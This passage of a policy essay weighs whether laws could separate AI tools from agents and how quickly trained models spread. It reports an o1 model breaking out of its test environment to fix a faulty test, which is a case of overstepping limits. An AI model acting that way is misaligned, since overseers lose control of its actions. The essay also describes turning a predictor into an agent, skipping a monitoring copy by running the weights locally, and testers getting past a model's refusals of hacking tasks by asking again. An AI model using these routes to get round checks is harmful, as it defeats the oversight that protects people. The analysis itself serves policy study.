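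These results depended heavily on the opening steps and the format of the log. On a sample of 100 problems, removing the three opening steps lowered the share solved from 33 to 24 percent for Qwen3.5-35B and from 42 to 28 percent for MiMo. When the whole log had to be in JSON, a rigid data format, Qwen3.5-35B solved only 4 percent and MiMo only 15 percent.

Base models were also unreliable. In one scaffold, Qwen3.5-35B solved 281 of the 500 problems at least once in eight tries, but only 67 of them every time. The finished, post-trained versions of the two models did much better:

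| | Qwen3.5-35B base | Qwen3.5-35B finished | MiMo-V2.5 base | MiMo-V2.5 finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Revised the fix after a failed test | 32% | 64% | 28% | 57% |
| Formally submitted an answer | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |
| Produced no fix at all | 23% | 13% | 35% | 2% |

Qin and colleagues call this comparison descriptive, because the finished models used the normal scaffold and the base models used the adapted one. Even so, the base models could already find files, edit them and run tests, but they often got stuck or stopped without finishing. Auto-GPT's users complained of much the same problems in 2023.

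Pre-training now sometimes includes records of agents at work, so a pre-trained model's ability to act as an agent does not show that ordinary text alone produced it. Qin and colleagues show the effect of such records in a model they trained with about 30 billion weights. The second stage of training used questions, answers and instructions but no agent records. By the end of that stage, 97 percent of the model's tool calls were valid, but it solved only 10 percent of the problems. The third stage added records resembling those of agents and quadrupled the length of text the model trained on. The score rose to 27 percent, and two further stages raised it only to 31 percent.

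The third stage changed two things at once, so we can't credit the whole rise to the agent records. But the model had already learned to call tools before that stage. After it, the model more often edited the right files, tested its changes and avoided loops, which is what we would expect it to learn from records of agents working.

The developers of the six open models may have added similar records. Qwen3.5-35B solved 34 percent of the problems in one scaffold, while Qwen3-30B, an earlier model of similar size, solved 7 percent. Either agent records or better general training could explain the difference.

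In a smaller experiment, Qin and colleagues trained four of the base models on the same 70,000 examples. The two weakest gained about 12 points each, rising from 7 percent to 19 or 20, while the two stronger ones gained about 3. Extra training seems to have helped most where the ability was missing, though four models are too few to be sure.

Memorisation could also have raised the base models' scores, since OpenAI had found that frontier models could reproduce some of this benchmark's fixes from memory. Qin and colleagues checked whether the models had looked for answers online and found attempts to use the network in only 0.6 percent of 24,000 runs, but this check can't detect memorised answers.

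### The dispute over tools and agents

People argued about how far tools are from agents long before anyone could measure it. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, then best known for evaluating charities, distinguished the two by who carries out the action. A tool calculates which action would best achieve a goal and shows the result to a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and takes the action itself. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves the driving to the user.

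Karnofsky offered the idea that a tool and an agent could share the same calculation as reassurance, since programmers could choose to stop at showing the result. But this is a problem for a law that permits tools and forbids agents. If the two share the same calculation, someone who has the tool only needs to replace the display with an instruction to act.

In the long essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that people will keep turning tool AIs into agents, partly for economic reasons. If a human check takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. As the AI gets faster, the human check accounts for a larger share of the delay, so a competitor gains more by removing it.

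Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to think can learn more efficiently than one that processes whatever it receives. An agent can always skip actions that don't help, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when to stop acting.

The economic argument is convincing, and the spread of coding agents fits it. But it concerns the demand for agents, not the work needed to build one. The argument about intelligence is harder to reconcile with the base models, which learned a lot about acting from a fixed collection of text. Gwern partly anticipated this, noting that GPT-3 could imitate agents after training on prediction alone.

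*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, goes further, claiming that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more "driven". It cites an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. The claim concerns whether a model will pursue goals nobody gave it. A user who wants an agent supplies the goal, so the forbidden agent could exist even if the claim is wrong.

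The engineer Eric Drexler makes the best-known case that society could do without general agents. He envisions advanced AI as many services, each with a bounded task, which people combine as needed. A program that designs a part doesn't need a lasting goal or control of a factory. Drexler doesn't dismiss the danger from agents. A passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a forum comment, describes the importance of such concerns as "assumed, not debated". The comment replies that anyone able to build safe general AI could probably use the same methods to build a dangerous agent, whether or not tools were among its parts. Drexler's argument gives people a reason not to build agents, but it doesn't make agents difficult to build. Similarly, many countries could enrich uranium but chose not to build a bomb.

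### Turning a "Scientist AI" into an agent

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a powerful system that isn't an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ways a system can act on the world. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most cases in which people lose control of an AI. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals and do nothing except estimate probabilities. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to judge how likely a statement is to be true. It would keep no memory between questions.

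The Scientist AI paper acknowledges that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. The user could write a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, uses a scaffold to carry out the answer, and includes the new observations in the next question. The program would supply the goal, the memory and the ability to act.

Bengio and colleagues' main technical defence is another copy of the Scientist AI, which would estimate the risk of each question or answer and block the dangerous ones. This could work while the developer runs the system, but someone running the weights on their own machines could leave out the second copy. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures aren't enough, and they also call for laws and treaties.

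The later mathematical work has the same limit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., 2026) gives guarantees against goals arising inside the system, but according to its abstract, these "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". Bengio doesn't regard every such use as a failure. In *Introducing LawZero*, which presents his nonprofit, he hopes a trustworthy predictor could eventually help people design safe agents.

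The experiment with base models comes close to testing this conversion. Qin and colleagues had each model predict what an agent would write next, and a scaffold carried out the prediction. The best base models succeeded on more than a third of the software problems. Bengio and colleagues had already observed that even an untuned language model can pursue a goal, because its output imitates what a person with that goal would have written. A full Scientist AI, which nobody has built, would learn to estimate what is true instead of imitating what people write, so it might make a better or a worse agent than a base model.

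### More enrichment or a paper design

Agentic training is more like further enrichment than like designing a bomb on paper. Both change the material itself, use the same kind of equipment as the stage before, and build on work already done. But agentic training can be much easier than enriching uranium, because anyone who has an open-weight model can rent the chips. DeepSWE's final run used about a three-hundredth of the chip-hours that DeepSeek used to train V3, though V3 is a much larger model. Training a model to compete with the best agents can take far more chip-hours, as it did for Cursor.

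The leading models on sale today have already had agentic training, so anyone with their weights can skip this stage. That person is closer to having a working agent than a state with enough plutonium is to having a bomb. The state still has to design, make and deliver a weapon, whereas the person needs only a small scaffold and chips to run the model.

The experiments suggest that a model's ability to act as an agent is mostly in its weights, and that training builds it in stages, which can begin before post-training. If a law permitted pre-trained models but banned agentic post-training, the ban would therefore come too late, because a permitted model could already have learned some of this ability from records of agents' actions.

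Setting a threshold by ability would also be difficult, because a model's test score can depend on the text format. An inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but the same copy of Qwen3.5-35B solved 4 percent of the test problems in one format and 33 percent in another.

Banning agents while letting tools keep improving could also make each conversion of a tool into an agent more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that tools with strong planning abilities would speed things up once somebody built agents. Its author considers accelerating research on agents so that they arrive before the tools' planning abilities grow too strong. That would be a drastic response to a risk nobody has measured, but the concern applies to any law that lets permitted models improve without limit.

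No published experiment seems to have started with a frontier model whose developer had excluded both agentic training and agents' records. The nearest case is Qin and colleagues' own model, which solved 10 percent of the problems at the end of its second stage. It was small by frontier standards and had trained on short stretches of text. A much larger model with the same restrictions might need only a scaffold, or it might call tools correctly and still fail to finish the work.

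## How long a trained model stays scarce

Plutonium that a state made in 1960 is still scarce, because anyone else who wants some has to make or steal it. A trained model may stay scarce for only a few months. Another developer may publish an equally good one, somebody may leak or steal the weights, a rival may copy its abilities by distillation, or training an equivalent may become cheap.

### Open-weight models

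Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how far open-weight models lag, Epoch AI takes the best one available on a given day and finds the last date on which the world's leading model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

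The result depends on what "clearly" means. Epoch resampled its data and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright increased the lag to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from five months earlier. The first rule can treat such a small difference as a tie. Since the choice of rule changes the lag by two months, the increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is growing.

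The true lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, estimates that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag was about seven months. For general ability, roughly six to eight months seems more realistic.

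The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag separately for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That makes the lag four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

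AISI warned against using this result to predict whether open models would match the large jumps it had just seen in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in April 2026. At first they didn't. In a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed frontier US models by a wide margin, The Decoder reported. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

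Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. On 16 October Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind on hacking. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports Anthropic's warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

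An open model's refusals are a weak obstacle. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI's testers asked again until it complied. Models with a given level of ability also need less hardware over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

### Leaks and theft

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and Meta couldn't get the files back. That July, Meta itself released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

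The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of its older models. Neither leak seems to have needed a break-in, because each company had already given the files to outsiders. Khan similarly had access through his job in the Netherlands when he copied centrifuge blueprints.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which set out five levels of security for AI developers, lists 38 distinct kinds of attack, from stolen passwords to spies on the staff. No developer seems to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, since a theft can go unnoticed and a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet. But judging from public evidence, far fewer models have spread through theft than through publication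 by their owners.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Companies commonly and legally distill their own models, but most leading developers forbid customers from distilling those models to build a competitor. In 2026, American companies and officials repeatedly accused Chinese developers of doing this.

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale | Answer |
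|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges | None when the press reported it |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot | over 3.4 million exchanges | None when the press reported it |
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges | None when the press reported it |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | over 28.8 million exchanges | Denied wrongdoing |
| July | White House | Moonshot | No figure | Denied |
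| September | OpenAI | Moonshot | No figure | None in the first report |

The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which says the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of them had responded. Liu's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made similar claims about DeepSeek in a memo to Congress earlier that month.

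*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter to US senators through which the June accusation became public. Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight* dates the alleged campaign from 22 April to 5 June and reports that nobody had independently verified the claims. The alleged 28.8 million exchanges, spread over nearly 25,000 accounts and 45 days, average about 26 per account per day, so a single account's usage would have looked much like that of a busy ordinary customer.

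Anthropic says it identified the companies in the February cases from internet addresses, account data and sometimes information from other firms. It says Moonshot and MiniMax mainly wanted examples of coding and tool use. If so, they were copying what agentic training had produced. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

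Anthropic has an interest in these claims. It supports limits on chip exports to China, and it argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for those limits because large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese industry research institute, dismissed the Alibaba accusation as an attempt to hold back China's progress (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). These are reasons to be careful about Anthropic's motives, but they don't explain the traffic.

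The evidence on Kimi K3 is weaker. In July the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop it. China's embassy in Washington called the allegations "entirely unfounded" (Business Today, *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*). Outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). A Moonshot manager credited the model's progress to original architecture, and Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Ball's concession is some evidence against the allegation, since OpenAI competes with Moonshot and later accused it of distillation itself.

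Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that distillation could cut the computing power developers need several-fold, though probably not tenfold across a broad range of abilities. It calls the evidence patchy. The amount of data doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

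A distilled model is also an imperfect copy. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems on a mathematics competition test. Of two models trained on its outputs, one with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 percent. Companies that want strong reasoning across many kinds of task will probably still have to do their own reinforcement learning. Distillation makes it cheaper for a rival to catch up, but the rival gains much less from it than from having the weights.

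### Cheaper rediscovery

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about a quarter of the computing OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the capabilities index, against 126 for GPT-4. Developers had learned to get much more from each chip-hour, though distillation may also have contributed.

Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8.4 months, an estimate cited in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*. At that rate, the computing needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, often rounded to 3, with a margin of error from 1.9 to 4.8. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a far higher factor of 16 to 60 a year.

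The two estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues used data that ended in 2023 and looked mainly at pre-training and at how well models predict text. Scher looked at later models, scored them on benchmarks and included the effects of post-training. Those later years included the arrival of reasoning models, which brought an unusually large improvement. Tuning a model to a benchmark also raises its score. Scher's method also counts the reduction in compute from distilling an existing model as progress, although a latecomer couldn't achieve that reduction without the earlier model.

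The answer also depends on which models one compares. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 after 21 months with about a sixth of the computing, so the computing needed fell by a factor of just under 3 a year. But Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 after less than seven months with about one eighty-sixth of the computing, which would imply a factor of thousands a year. More plausibly, xAI used its chips wastefully, and Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size.

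A developer's own figures may be a better guide to progress in methods, although outsiders can't easily check them. According to 李, Moonshot says K3's architecture made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. The two models came out a year apart, so this yearly gain is close to the lower estimate.

Suppose a training run costs $100 million at the end of 2026 and chip prices stay the same. If the computing needed to reach the same level of ability falls by a factor of *f* each year, the cost after *t* years is $100 million divided by *f*<sup>*t*</sup>. It reaches $1 million when *f*<sup>*t*</sup> = 100, so *t* = ln 100 / ln *f*.

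| Yearly factor | Time until the run costs $1 million | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | early 2031 |
| 16 | 1.7 years | August 2028 |
| 60 | 1.1 years | February 2028 |

Cheaper chips would bring these dates forward. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites a fall in hardware costs of about 30 percent a year, which would shorten the 4.2 years to 3.2. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* cites a separate estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, which expects the cost of a given ability to fall about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a hundredfold fall would take 3.3 years, which is close to the first figure.

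The $1 million would pay for the final run but not the experiments before it. The trend could also slow, since nobody knows how small a model can get before it loses the ability.

### Why the frontier stays ahead

The cost of the leading training runs has recently risen by a factor of 3.5 a year. If that continues, and the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 3 a year, matching last year's best model would cost about a tenth as much as training this year's best. A company with a tenth of the leader's budget would therefore stay about a year behind. Epoch AI finds spending gaps at least this large, with Anthropic spending over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

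Open-weight developers are doing better than that calculation predicts. To stay only six months behind on a tenth of the budget, they would need efficiency to improve nearly 30-fold a year. Distillation and ideas that spread between companies are probably helping them. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months. Tuning for benchmarks may also make open-weight models look closer to the leading models than they are.

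A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model only 3.4 months older. But Anthropic's Fable 5 was already nine points ahead of both on the same index. The AI newsletter Interconnects predicts that the best closed models will keep making more valuable tasks possible, which would leave open ones in "perpetual catch-up".

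Chips also remain scarce. *The Open Weight Paradox* puts about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters, by performance, in the United States and about 15 percent in China. Smugglers get some chips through, and American prosecutors broke up one network that had moved at least $160 million worth. Prices have fallen most for running models rather than training them. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about two years.

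Running a few agents is already cheap. One long attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Serving millions of users takes far more chips. 李 reports that within 48 hours of releasing K3, Moonshot was close to the limit of its chips and stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions.

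Developers can also prevent others from distilling their best systems by not letting outsiders query them. Epoch AI's data lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased. Weaker restrictions have worked less well. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but says the companies it accused got in through resellers that ran networks of fraudulent accounts, one with more than 20,000 accounts at once. Companies that withhold a model can still use it for their own research, which Epoch AI thinks could widen their lead in the next few years.

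### The comparison with cheaper centrifuges

If Kemp is right about centrifuges, the technical barrier has fallen in both fields. But every country that wants enriched uranium still has to build and run its own plant, however cheap the machines become. That takes time and gives other governments a chance to notice. With AI, once a single developer has repeated the work and published the weights, everyone else can download them.

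The date when somebody publishes an equivalent model matters more than the date when a model becomes cheap to train. In the worked example, the cost of training falls by a factor of 3 a year and reaches $1 million in 2031. But if open-weight models stay six to eight months behind, by the summer of 2027 people could download a model as good as the best one from late 2026.

That forecast depends on at least one well-funded developer continuing to release its model weights. Epoch AI says companies often change their minds about doing so. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed models, and Meta, which once argued strongly for open ones, has wavered. If all the leading open-weight developers stopped, newcomers would have to train, distil or steal a model, and the falling cost of training would matter much more.
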